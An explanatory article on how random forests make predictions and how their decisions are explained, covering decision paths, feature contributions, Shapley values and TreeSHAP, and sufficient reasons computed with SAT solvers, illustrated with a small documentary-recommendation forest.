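# Decision paths in random forests as explanations, and why their reasons confuse users

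## How a random forest makes a prediction, and why its reason is hard to state

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts an outcome by combining many decision trees. Each tree puts a case through a series of simple tests to reach an answer, and the forest predicts the answer that most of the trees reached. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the method its standard form in *Random Forests*. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, counts it among the most widely used frameworks for prediction. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) lists applications in medicine, ecology, agriculture, astronomy and traffic planning.

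People who rely on a forest's predictions, or are affected by them, often want to know the reason for a particular prediction. Anyone with access to the forest can inspect any test in any tree, but there are usually far too many trees to read them all. The tests that decide a prediction also often concern features with no obvious bearing on the outcome. For example, a streaming service might recommend a documentary about the deep sea because the viewer likes baking shows.

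### One tree, one path

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then-else rules that a computer derives from past cases, using each case's features (facts about the case) and outcome. *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the manual of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, contains a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species by petal width. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the tree predicts species 0. Otherwise, a second test predicts species 1 for petals up to 1.75 cm wide and species 2 for wider ones. The first test is called the root, and the end points that contain the answers are called leaves. A flower with petals 1.2 cm wide fails the first test, passes the second and reaches the leaf for species 1. That sequence of tests from root to leaf is the flower's *decision path*.

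The computer builds the tree from the root down. At each point it compares the possible tests and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity. If $p_k$ is the share of a group with outcome $k$, the impurity of the group is

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

which is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and, with two outcomes, peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly. The score of a test is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size, and lower is better.

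In an invented example, five of ten viewers watched a deep-sea documentary. Four of the ten like baking shows, and all four watched it; of the other six, one did. A test on baking scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278, or about 0.17. A test on space films divides the viewers into two groups of five, one with three watchers and one with two. It scores 0.48, hardly better than no test. The computer splits on baking because its score is lower. The calculation includes no information about what baking is or whether liking it could be related to the sea.

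The same procedure then runs inside each group and never revises an earlier test. According to scikit-learn, practical algorithms take this greedy approach, choosing the best next step, because finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem.

A *reason* for a prediction is a statement of the features, or feature values, that someone offers as its basis. In a single tree, the conditions on the path, joined with "and", form a reason that is true of the case and guarantees the tree's answer. In *Statistical Modeling*, an essay from the same year as the forest paper, Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability and described a large tree he had grown in the late 1970s to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One of its tests was whether a case came from "District N", where delays were longer. Breiman presented the tree to the state's judges and didn't comment on that test.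 On the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

The story shows how readable a tree is, and it also shows a reader inferring much more than the tree contains. The test recorded a longer delay in District N but not whose fault it was, and the judge supplied the cause. The test may also have been less reliable than it looked. Breiman reports in the same essay that removing a random 2 or 3% of the training cases can produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. Each such tree would have given the judges different reasons that were about equally well supported.

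### From one tree to a forest

Single trees rated only a B for prediction. A random forest improves on them by growing many different trees and combining their predictions. Breiman's procedure works as follows.

1. It draws a random sample of the training cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all.
2. It grows a tree on that sample. At every node it first picks a few features at random, then chooses the best test using only those features. This step is *feature subsampling*.
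3. It lets the tree grow to full size, without pruning it back.
4. It repeats all this, typically a hundred times or more.

The number of candidate features at each node is a setting. Breiman tried a single feature, and also a number close to the base-2 logarithm of the total. By default, scikit-learn uses the square root of the total when the outcome is a category, so with 100 features each node gets 10 candidates.

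To predict a new case, the computer runs it down every tree. In Breiman's definition, each tree then casts one vote, and the outcome with the most votes wins. If the outcome is a number, the forest averages the trees' numbers. Some current software, such as scikit-learn, averages the trees' probabilities even when the outcome is a category. The two rules can disagree. If three trees give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the vote is "no" by two to one, but the average is 0.57, which gives "yes". When every leaf contains training cases of only one outcome, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the rules agree. The examples that follow use votes.

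A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. Breiman compared the two on ten data sets in his essay, and the forest had a lower error on all of them. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for a breast cancer data set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

The improvement comes from errors cancelling, and errors cancel only to the extent that the trees make different ones. O'Connell gives an exact formula for a forest of $B$ trees that averages their predictions:

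$$\text{variance of the forest} = \frac{1}{B}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single tree's prediction and $C$ is the covariance between two trees' predictions, which measures how much they move together. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $C = 0.3$, the forest's variance is 0.307 with a hundred trees and 0.3007 with a thousand. Adding trees shrinks the first term but barely changes the second, so the variance stays above 0.3. Feature subsampling lowers this limit by making the trees less alike. Without it, one strong feature would sit at the top of nearly every tree.

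A random forest can be accurate even when its individual trees are poor. Breiman built an artificial problem with ten classes and a thousand yes/no features, each carrying very little information. With 25 random features per node, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time, while the forest was wrong 2.8% of the time. The lowest possible error rate was 1.0%. Using one tree's path to explain that forest's prediction would therefore mean relying on a tree that is usually wrong.

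*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found, in simulations of numerical prediction, that feature subsampling tends to help when the features are correlated and to hurt when many of them are irrelevant. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) shows that subsampling also brings uninformative features into the trees earlier. It therefore affects which features appear in the reasons.

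For anyone who wants an explanation, the larger drawback is that there is no longer a single readable path. The default forest in scikit-learn has 100 trees, so every prediction has 100 paths, and some of them usually end in a vote for another class. If each path has ten tests, that makes a thousand conditions. Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. Haddouchi and Berrado say that the process of building a forest is easy to understand, but that the resulting forest is a black box because of the number and depth of its trees. Every condition can be inspected, but there are too many to follow, and no single path produced the result.

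### Ana, Ben and three trees

A forest small enough to read in full makes it possible to see what else is wrong besides size. This one predicts whether a viewer will like a documentary about the deep sea. It has three yes/no features: whether the viewer likes space films (S), baking shows (B) and nature series (N). Its three trees are these:

- **Tree 1:** yes if B; otherwise yes if S; otherwise no.
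- **Tree 2:** yes if N; otherwise no.
- **Tree 3:** yes if B; otherwise no.

Ana likes space films and nature series but not baking shows. Of the three, Ben likes only baking shows. Between them they take six decision paths.

| Viewer | Tree | Decision path | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | does not like baking → likes space | yes |
| Ana | 2 | likes nature | yes |
| Ana | 3 | does not like baking | no |
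| Ben | 1 | likes baking | yes |
| Ben | 2 | does not like nature | no |
| Ben | 3 | likes baking | yes |

Both get a "yes" by two votes to one. Ana's "yes" is easy to accept. Trees 1 and 2 voted for the documentary, and she likes space films and nature series, so she sounds like someone who would enjoy strange creatures in the dark. But her path through Tree 1 also includes the fact that she does *not* like baking shows. It would be odd to include that in the reason, since Tree 1 would also have voted "yes" if she did like them.

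Ben's case is worse, although his paths are shorter. On his paths, the two trees that voted "yes" each checked only whether he likes baking shows. He would still get a "yes" if he also liked space films, nature series or both, but all three trees would vote "no" if he didn't like baking shows. So the forest's true reason is that Ben likes baking shows, and nothing in the forest connects baking to the sea. Ben will be puzzled, and a more careful account of the trees won't help him, because he already has the whole account.

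*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls a model *inscrutable* if people can inspect it and still cannot understand it, and *nonintuitive* if they can understand it but it rests on statistical relationships that defy intuition. A forest of 100 deep trees is inscrutable. Ben can fully understand his forest, but it gives him a *counter-intuitive reason*, one that conflicts with what he expects, either in the feature it names or in the direction of that feature's effect. Cutting a large forest down to a readable size deals with inscrutability, but it may well give more people counter-intuitive reasons like Ben's.

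### Faithful, plausible, and a good basis

When Ben objects that the reason makes no sense, he could mean any of three things. He may doubt that the forest reached its prediction this way. He may accept that it did but find the explanation unconvincing. Or he may think that a taste for baking is a bad basis for recommending documentaries. Each objection calls for a different kind of evidence, and much confusion about explanations comes from answering one objection with evidence that addresses another.

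An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for models that process language and criticized researchers for often failing to say which they were measuring. An explanation can have either property without the other. "Because you like baking shows" is faithful to Ben's forest, but Ben doesn't find it plausible. "Because you enjoy learning about the natural world" might please him, but it is false because the only tree that had a question about nature, Tree 2, voted against the documentary.

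A convincing but false explanation is the more dangerous of the two, because nothing prompts the reader to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Testing whether it helps them doesn't measure its faithfulness to how the model works either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that explains its predictions by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model works.

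*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes testing the faithfulness of language model explanations as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process and have to rely on indirect measures that may disagree. Faithfulness is much easier to test in a forest, where the paths are the decision process. With three yes/no features there are only eight possible viewers, so anyone can check a claim about Ben's forest by running all eight. Large forests cannot be checked exhaustively, and a short explanation of one will always leave something out. Even for Ben's forest, "Because you like baking shows" omits Tree 2's opposing vote. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

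Whether the pattern is a good basis for the prediction depends on facts about the world, which a faithful explanation of the model may not settle. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates explaining how a model made a decision from justifying it, which means showing why the decision is a good one. People who like baking shows may really tend to like deep-sea documentaries because both suit a quiet evening, or the few baking fans in the training data may just happen to have watched one. The computer would grow the same trees in either case, and Ben would read the same paths.

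Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually bridge this gap with intuition, by judging whether the rule seems reasonable. That works for rules that are obviously good or bad. But machine learning is worth using because it finds real patterns that no one would have guessed, and people can't distinguish these from accidental patterns by intuition, because both look equally strange. Selbst and Barocas recommend looking outside the model, at how its developers built it and what they considered.

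## Scoring the features along the paths

Ana's three decision paths contain only four tests in total, so they are easy to read. For a full-sized forest, the usual approach is to compute one number per feature and show the user a short ranked list. The several ways to compute that number give different results even for Ana's tiny forest, and in a large forest nobody can resolve the differences by reading the paths.

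### Counting tests and adding up impurity

The simplest procedure is to count how often the tests along the paths use each feature. *Intervention in prediction measure* (Epifanio, 2017) runs a case down every tree, calculates the percentage of tests on each path that use each feature, and averages the percentages over the trees. On Ana's path through Tree 1, half the tests use baking and half use space films. All the tests on her path through Tree 2 use nature series, and all those on her path through Tree 3 use baking. The averages are 50% for baking, 33% for nature and 17% for space.

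So baking tops the list for a viewer who doesn't like baking shows and got her recommendation despite that. Counting needs only the structure of the trees, and it works even for forests that predict several outcomes at once, where there is no agreed measure of accuracy to build a score on. But a count doesn't show which way a test pushed the prediction. It also gives higher scores to features with many possible cut-off points, because standard trees, as Epifanio notes, are biased towards choosing them.

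Another approach uses the Gini impurity, the measure of class mixing that the tests in each tree were chosen to reduce. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, take the impurity before each test on the path, subtract the impurity of the branch the case followed, and credit the difference to the feature tested. They add up each feature's credits along the path and average the totals over the trees. A feature's average score over all the training cases equals its standard importance for the whole forest.

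Ana's scores here assume that all eight combinations of tastes are equally common. Tree 1 then votes "yes" for three quarters of viewers, an impurity of 0.375. Among viewers who don't like baking shows, it votes "yes" for half, an impurity of 0.5, so the baking test scores −0.125 because it made the vote less certain. In Tree 3, the fact that Ana doesn't like baking shows reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0 and scores +0.5. Averaged over the three trees, baking scores +0.125, and space and nature score +0.17 each. Baking's score is positive even though the test made Tree 3 certain to vote "no", because the calculation measures only how certain the vote is.

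Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, restore the direction by separating the trees that agree with the forest from those that dissent. For each group they add up the impurity at every node on the case's paths, feature by feature. If $e_c$ is the list of sums from the agreeing trees, $e_{\neg c}$ the list from the dissenting trees, and $p_c$ and $p_{\neg c}$ are the forest's probabilities for the predicted outcome and the other one, the score is

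$$e = (p_{\neg c} + 0.01)\,e_c - p_c\,e_{\neg c},$$

which they then rescale to a standard length. The weights look backwards, since the agreeing trees get the smaller one. But there are more of those trees. In a 90-to-10 vote, 90 trees with a weight of about 0.1 count for as much as 10 trees with a weight of 0.9. The 0.01 stops every score from being zero when the vote is unanimous.

Before rescaling, Ana's scores are −0.20 for baking and +0.17 each for space and nature, which reflect what happened much better. They are still rough because the method counts Tree 1's baking test as support for "yes", the way the tree voted, even though not liking baking shows made that vote less likely.

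Vascotto and colleagues wanted scores they could average with those from a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. They judged the results by robustness, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations. Robustness is useful but doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that gave every viewer the same list would be perfectly robust.

### Adding up the changes in the prediction

A more direct method tracks the prediction itself instead of impurity. Every node in a tree has a value, the share of training cases at that node with the outcome "yes". As Ana moves down the tree, the value changes, and the method credits each change to the feature just tested. The total for a feature, averaged over the trees, is its *feature contribution*.

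Palczewska and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, extended an earlier version of this idea to forests that predict categories. The software developer Ando Saabas put the same procedure into treeinterpreter, a free add-on for scikit-learn, and many papers call the results Saabas values. The add-on's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the formula in words: the prediction equals a "bias" plus the contributions of all the features. The bias is the average value at the roots. For a forest of $T$ trees,

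$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(\text{root}) + \sum_j c_j(x), \qquad c_j(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{n \text{ tests } j}\big[v_t(\text{next node}) - v_t(n)\big],$$

where $v_t(n)$ is the value at node $n$ of tree $t$, and the inner sum covers the nodes on the case's path that test feature $j$.

For Ana the calculation looks like this:

| Tree | Value at the root | Value after each test | Changes |
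|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | not baking: 0.50; space: 1.00 | B −0.25, S +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | nature: 1.00 | N +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | not baking: 0.00 | B −0.50 |
| Average | 0.58 | final value: 0.67 | B −0.25, S +0.17, N +0.17 |

Adding the contributions to 0.58, the forest's average over all viewers, gives 0.67, the two votes out of three that Ana got. The sum always equals the average of the leaf values, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. That average is guaranteed to match the share of votes only when every leaf is pure, as the leaves are here.

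Baking still has the largest score in absolute value, but the score is now negative. Sorting the list by absolute value and dropping the signs would lose the only improvement over counting.

A contribution is also a comparison with the average viewer, so it depends on who the other viewers are. If nine in ten of them liked nature series, Tree 2 would start at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and nature's contribution for Ana would fall from 0.17 to 0.03, even though the trees and her votes would stay the same. A feature can therefore decide a tree's vote and still have a small contribution, because nearly everyone shares it.

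### Why the order of the tests matters

Tree 1 tests baking first and space films second. Reversing the order gives "yes if S; otherwise yes if B; otherwise no", which returns the same answer for every possible viewer. Ana's path through the reversed tree has only one test, because she likes space films. That test raises the value from 0.75 to 1, and baking gets no score instead of −0.25.

This can lower a feature's score when the feature matters more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that score a patient's risk of a disease. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. The tree tests fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the value from 20 to 40 and cough raises it from 40 to 80. Their contributions are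 20 and 40. The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and tests cough first. For the same patient, cough now raises the value from 25 to 50 and fever raises it from 50 to 90. Cough's contribution has dropped from 40 to 25, even though cough matters more in the second tree.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes this error as a bias that depends on a feature's depth in the tree. Suppose a tree answers "yes" only to viewers who have all four of a set of independent features, each of which half the viewers have. For a viewer who has all four, the average value starts at 1/16 and doubles at each test. The contributions are therefore about 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.50, although the four features play the same role. The feature at the root gets the smallest contribution, even though the computer chose it first and it is probably the most useful.

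The cure comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Treat the features as the members. Reveal them one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected prediction, repeat this for every possible order, and average. With $M$ features, and $v(A)$ for the prediction expected when only the features in the set $A$ are known, the *Shapley value* of feature $j$ is

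$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \text{ without } j} \frac{|A|!\,(M-|A|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $A$ come before $j$.

Only Tree 1 needs averaging for Ana, because the other trees use one feature each. If baking comes first, baking gets −0.25 and space gets +0.50. If space comes first, space gets +0.25 and baking gets 0, since this tree always predicts "yes" for a space fan. The averages are −0.125 for baking and +0.375 for space. Over the whole forest, baking gets −0.21, space +0.125 and nature +0.17, so space and nature no longer tie. The total is still 0.67.

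Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that sum to the prediction, give zero to a feature that never changes $v$, and never fall when a model comes to rely more on a feature. However, they can give a nonzero score to a feature that the decision path never tests. None of Ben's paths tests space films, so his split-by-split contribution for that feature is zero. His Shapley value for it is −0.04, because a person is less likely than average to get a "yes" from Tree 1 if all we know about them is that they dislike space films.

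Averaging over every order would normally be impractical, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. *TreeSHAP*, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, avoids this by going down each tree once and tracking what proportion of the sets would end up in each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, an explanation took 0.08 seconds.

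Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. An equal split, which is the Shapley answer, was the most popular. Fewer people gave fever the larger share, and fewer still gave it to cough, as the split-by-split method does. This is evidence that people find the Shapley division plausible for one very symmetrical tree.

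For random forests, the choice between the two methods may not matter much. Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, computed both kinds of score on 164 public data sets and found that they were very highly correlated and ranked the features similarly. The split-by-split scores took orders of magnitude less computation. The two methods agree because feature subsampling makes different trees test the features in different orders, so a forest already does some of the averaging over orders. Lundberg and colleagues proved that the methods give the same answer with yes/no features and infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their tests at random. Real forests choose the best test among a few candidates, so the two answers are only close. Loecher and Wu add that both sets of scores tend to overfit the training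 data, so agreement between them does not rule out overfitting.

### Correlated features

To calculate $v(A)$, the algorithm needs a way to handle the features that are not in $A$. The example assumes that all eight kinds of viewer are equally common, which makes the features independent, so the choice of method makes no difference. In real data, viewers' tastes are often correlated, and the choice can affect $v(A)$.

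TreeSHAP comes in two versions. The *interventional* version fills in the unknown features with values from a background sample of other cases, regardless of the known features' values. The *path-dependent* version follows both branches when it reaches a test on an unknown feature and weights each by the share of training cases that took it, so it needs no background sample.

Suppose half of viewers like baking shows and half like space films, but 80% of those who dislike baking like space films, compared with 20% of those who like baking. Tree 1 now predicts "yes" for 90% of viewers. The two versions give different expected predictions for someone known only to dislike baking. The interventional version assumes a 50% chance that this person likes space films, the rate among all viewers, and gives 0.5. The path-dependent version uses the 80% recorded in the tree and gives 0.8. Baking's score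 for Ana in Tree 1 is therefore −0.20 in the interventional version and −0.05 in the path-dependent one.

Reversing the tree again, so that it tests space first, leaves the interventional score at −0.20 but changes the path-dependent score from −0.05 to −0.20, even though the tree still gives every viewer the same answer. Shapley's averaging was supposed to remove the effect of the order of the tests, but the path-dependent score still depends on that order when features are correlated.

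Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that a tree's layout can change which feature ranks first. They constructed two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally well on impurity, so training could easily have produced either. For at least 27% of cases, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree. Filom and colleagues worked at an American lender, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision. A lender could give an applicant a different main factor because of a detail of the tree's layout that had no effect on the decision.

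Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent scores can still differ from interventional scores however large the data set is. They also point out that two of the most popular tree packages, XGBoost and LightGBM, use the path-dependent version. Filom and colleagues show that this version is in general neither the interventional average nor the empirical conditional expectation, which is the average prediction for cases that really share the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, nevertheless describes it as the empirical conditional expectation.

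A true conditional expectation would have a different drawback, because it can give credit to features the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns its first feature and ignores a correlated second one. If the two agree 90% of the time and both equal 1 for the input being explained, knowing only the second feature raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The second feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.2, against 0.3 for the feature the model uses. That value reflects the correlation in the data but is not faithful to the model. The interventional version gives the ignored feature zero.

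The interventional version is therefore better for explaining what a forest did, but it needs a background sample. The software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 cases. More cases reduce the error but slow the calculation, and some of the filled-in combinations of feature values may not match any real viewer. Liu and colleagues offer a faster algorithm, FastPD, which makes larger samples practical.

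### Weighting trees by the shape of their paths

All these scores treat every tree's path as equally trustworthy. Park (2026), in *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals*, tests whether the path itself shows how much to trust the tree's vote. Each node has a majority outcome among its training cases, and that majority can flip further down the path. Park sorts paths into six patterns, including those that never flip, those that flip once near the start or near the end, and those that flip back and forth.

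On 36 data sets with two outcomes, votes from paths that never flipped were right 92% of the time, and votes from paths with a single late flip only 41%. Much of this gap reflects which outcome the paths voted for, so it doesn't by itself show that steady paths deserve more trust. Most trees start with the more common outcome in the majority, so a path has to flip at least once to vote for the rarer one. Of some 20.6 million steady paths, only about 23,000 voted for the rarer outcome.

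Park therefore compares like with like. The weight of a tree's vote is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{support},\ \text{pattern},\ \text{vote})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{support},\ \text{vote})},$$

where "support" is how strongly the whole forest backs the outcome that this tree voted for. A tree counts for more than one vote if its pattern has done better than others in the same position. The estimates come from held-out parts of the training data.

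Accuracy was on average 0.26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary forest. It rose on 29 data sets, tied on 2 and fell on 5. On the 19 data sets that Park kept aside until the design was final, the average gain was 0.27 points. Most of the gain came from a few data sets. On the seven where a measure taken from the forest predicted the most benefit, the gain averaged 0.99 points, and strengthening the weights raised that to 1.48.

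So paths contain some information about reliability, mostly when the vote is close. The most reliable pattern differed between data sets, so it doesn't provide a rule of thumb. Anyone who uses such weights also has to apply them to the feature contributions, or the contributions will no longer add up to the prediction.

### What a list of scores leaves out

A list with one number per feature cannot show that some features matter only in combination. Saabas's blog post *Random forest interpretation* (2016) gives the textbook example, in which the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome. The split-by-split method gives all the credit to the feature tested second, and Shapley values divide it equally, but neither list shows that the features are useful only together.

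Combinations of features can even hide one of them completely. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5. Knowing only the first feature raises it to 10, knowing only the second lowers it to 3, and knowing both raises it to 12. The separate effects, +5 and −2, add up to 3, but the combined effect is 7. Shapley values split the extra 4 evenly, so the first feature gets 5 + 2 = 7 and the second gets −2 + 2 = 0, which would make the second feature look irrelevant to a reader.

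TreeSHAP can report the effects of feature pairs separately, as *interaction values*. In Ana's forest, baking and space have an interaction value of +0.08, because Ana doesn't like baking shows and Tree 1 would have predicted "no" if she didn't like space films either. But 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and combinations of three or more need further terms, so the result is no longer the short list that scoring was meant to produce.

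The scores also don't show what would have changed the outcome. If Ana didn't like space films, Tree 1 would switch to "no" and she would lose the recommendation by two votes to one. Yet subtracting her Shapley value for space films, +0.125, from 0.67 leaves 0.54, which is still a narrow "yes". This is because the subtraction compares Ana with a viewer whose taste in space films is unknown, not with one who dislikes them. She would also lose the recommendation if she didn't like nature series, whereas the vote would become unanimous if she started to like baking shows. To find out which of her tastes are enough to guarantee the "yes", we need a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the forest's prediction whatever the others are.

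## Reducing many paths to one rule that is true of the forest

Every case that meets all the conditions on a tree's decision path is guaranteed the same vote from that tree. But most paths include conditions that the vote doesn't depend on, and a forest has many paths. To get a short rule that still has a guarantee, we delete conditions and check after each deletion that the outcome stays the same.

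### Redundant conditions in a single tree

Ana's path through Tree 1 includes her dislike of baking shows, but the tree's vote didn't depend on it. We can confirm this mechanically by following both branches at the baking test and checking the leaves that a space fan can reach. All of them give "yes", so we can drop the baking condition.

Testing space films first would shorten Ana's path but add a redundant condition to Ben's, which would become "does not like space films, likes baking". Any tree that predicts "yes" for fans of either has to test one of the two first, so the path for someone who likes only the other will always include an unnecessary condition.

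Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths with arbitrarily more conditions than the reason requires. Trees without redundancy exist only for a very restricted class of functions, which training is unlikely to produce. Their experiments found redundant conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, in textbook examples, and even in trees optimized to be as small as possible. Sometimes these conditions made up a large part of the path.

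Usually only part of a decision tree's path is the reason for its prediction, although Breiman assumed the whole path was when he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor who reads a full path may be distracted from the symptoms that matter. Removing the redundant conditions from a single tree's paths takes polynomial time and is almost instant in practice.

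### Deleting conditions from a forest's reason

The simplest rule guaranteed to hold for a forest combines all the conditions on the paths taken in the trees that voted for the predicted outcome. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues call this the *direct reason* in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021). Anyone who meets all these conditions takes the same paths through those trees, which form a majority, so the prediction can't change.

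Ben's direct reason is that he likes baking shows. Ana's is that she doesn't like baking shows but likes space films and nature series. Her reason describes her completely, so it explains very little.

A *sufficient reason* must also fix the prediction, but with nothing in it that could be dropped. If $F$ is the forest and $x$ the case, a set $t$ of the case's feature values is a sufficient reason when

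$$F(z) = F(x)\ \text{ for every possible case } z \text{ that shares the values in } t,$$

and no smaller part of $t$ has the same property. To find one, start with the direct reason and try to delete each condition in turn. Keep the deletion if no possible viewer who meets the remaining conditions would get a different prediction.

| Condition to delete from Ana's reason | Conditions left | Viewer who would get a "no" | Decision |
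|---|---|---|---|
| does not like baking | likes space, likes nature | none | delete |
| likes space | likes nature | someone who likes only nature | keep |
| likes nature | likes space | someone who likes only space | keep |

Ana's only sufficient reason is therefore that she likes space films and nature series. One pass through the conditions is enough, because a condition that was needed when more of the others were in place will still be needed when fewer are left.

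The starting point and the order of deletions can affect the result, though. For a viewer who likes all three kinds of programme, the direct reason is "likes baking shows and nature series", which deletion can only shorten to "likes baking shows". If we start from the full description of the viewer instead, trying to delete baking first leaves "likes space films and nature series", while trying it last leaves "likes baking shows" again. Both are sufficient reasons, and the choice between them can depend on what the user finds sensible.

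### Checking each deletion with a solver

In Ana's forest, each check involves at most four viewers. With 100 yes/no features, ten of them fixed, a check would involve about $10^{27}$ viewers. A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, can do the check without going through the viewers one at a time.

The formula has a true/false variable for each tree. A variable can be true only if its tree votes against the predicted outcome, and enough variables must be true to change the result. The formula also includes the conditions still in the candidate reason. Any solution is a counterexample, so the deleted condition goes back in. If the solver proves there is no solution, the condition was redundant.

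For example, after the baking condition is removed, changing Ana's result would take two "no" votes. Because she likes space films and nature series, Trees 1 and 2 must both vote "yes". Only Tree 3 can still vote "no", so the formula has no solution.

Audemard and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in polynomial time. Solvers still do well in practice. Izza and Marques-Silva report in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) that their method scales to forests of realistic size and was significantly faster than a leading heuristic that treats the forest as a black box.

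The formula must capture how thresholds on the same numeric feature are related. Suppose a forest has three trees, which vote "yes" for viewers over 30, viewers over 20, and baking fans, respectively. A 35-year-old who dislikes baking gets two "yes" votes. If the formula treats "over 30" and "over 20" as unrelated facts, deleting "over 20" will seem to fail, because the solver can return an impossible viewer who is over 30 but not over 20. The explanation would then be "you are over 30 and over 20".

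That rule is true but redundant. Adding the fact that "over 30" implies "over 20" to the formula excludes the impossible viewer and shortens the reason to "you are over 30". Real forests can have dozens of thresholds on the same feature, so without these implications a "sufficient reason" may contain many unnecessary conditions.

### Majority reasons

Audemard and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation. A *majority reason* is a set of feature values that by itself fixes the vote of more than half the trees, and would not if any value were dropped. The deletion procedure is the same, but each check now takes the trees one at a time and counts how many of their votes are fixed. Checking a single tree is easy, so no solver is needed.

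For Ana and Ben, the majority reasons are the same as the sufficient reasons. The two would differ in a forest where one tree votes "yes" for people who like baking shows, another for people who don't, and a third for people who like space films. Everyone who likes space films gets exactly two "yes" votes, so liking space films is a sufficient reason. But it fixes the vote of only one tree, because the second "yes" comes from a different tree depending on whether the viewer likes baking shows. Ana's majority reason in this forest would have to include her dislike of baking shows, even though it doesn't affect the result.

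Audemard and colleagues prove that a majority reason can contain arbitrarily many irrelevant conditions of this kind. Every majority reason fixes the forest's prediction, so it contains a sufficient reason. But not every sufficient reason is a majority reason, as the example above and one of their own show, although they write in their introduction that every one is.

The computational costs are as follows:

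| Kind of reason | Finding one | Finding a shortest one |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | one run through the forest | there is only one |
| Majority | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sufficient | DP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

An NP-complete problem has solutions that are quick to check, but no known algorithm can always find them in polynomial time. "DP-complete" reflects the need to show both that a sufficient reason has no counterexample with its full set of conditions and that it has one if any condition is removed. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are thought to be harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

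Audemard and colleagues measured this difference on 250 cases from each of 15 data sets, allowing ten minutes per reason. They found a shortest sufficient reason for only 10 cases, all from the same data set. On a small data set about students' job placements, with 13 features and 25 trees, they found every other kind of reason within the limit, usually quickly. On images of handwritten 4s and 9s, with 5,000 features and 85 trees, the search for a shortest majority reason never finished. But stopping the search after 10 seconds still gave a reason significantly shorter than the sufficient one.

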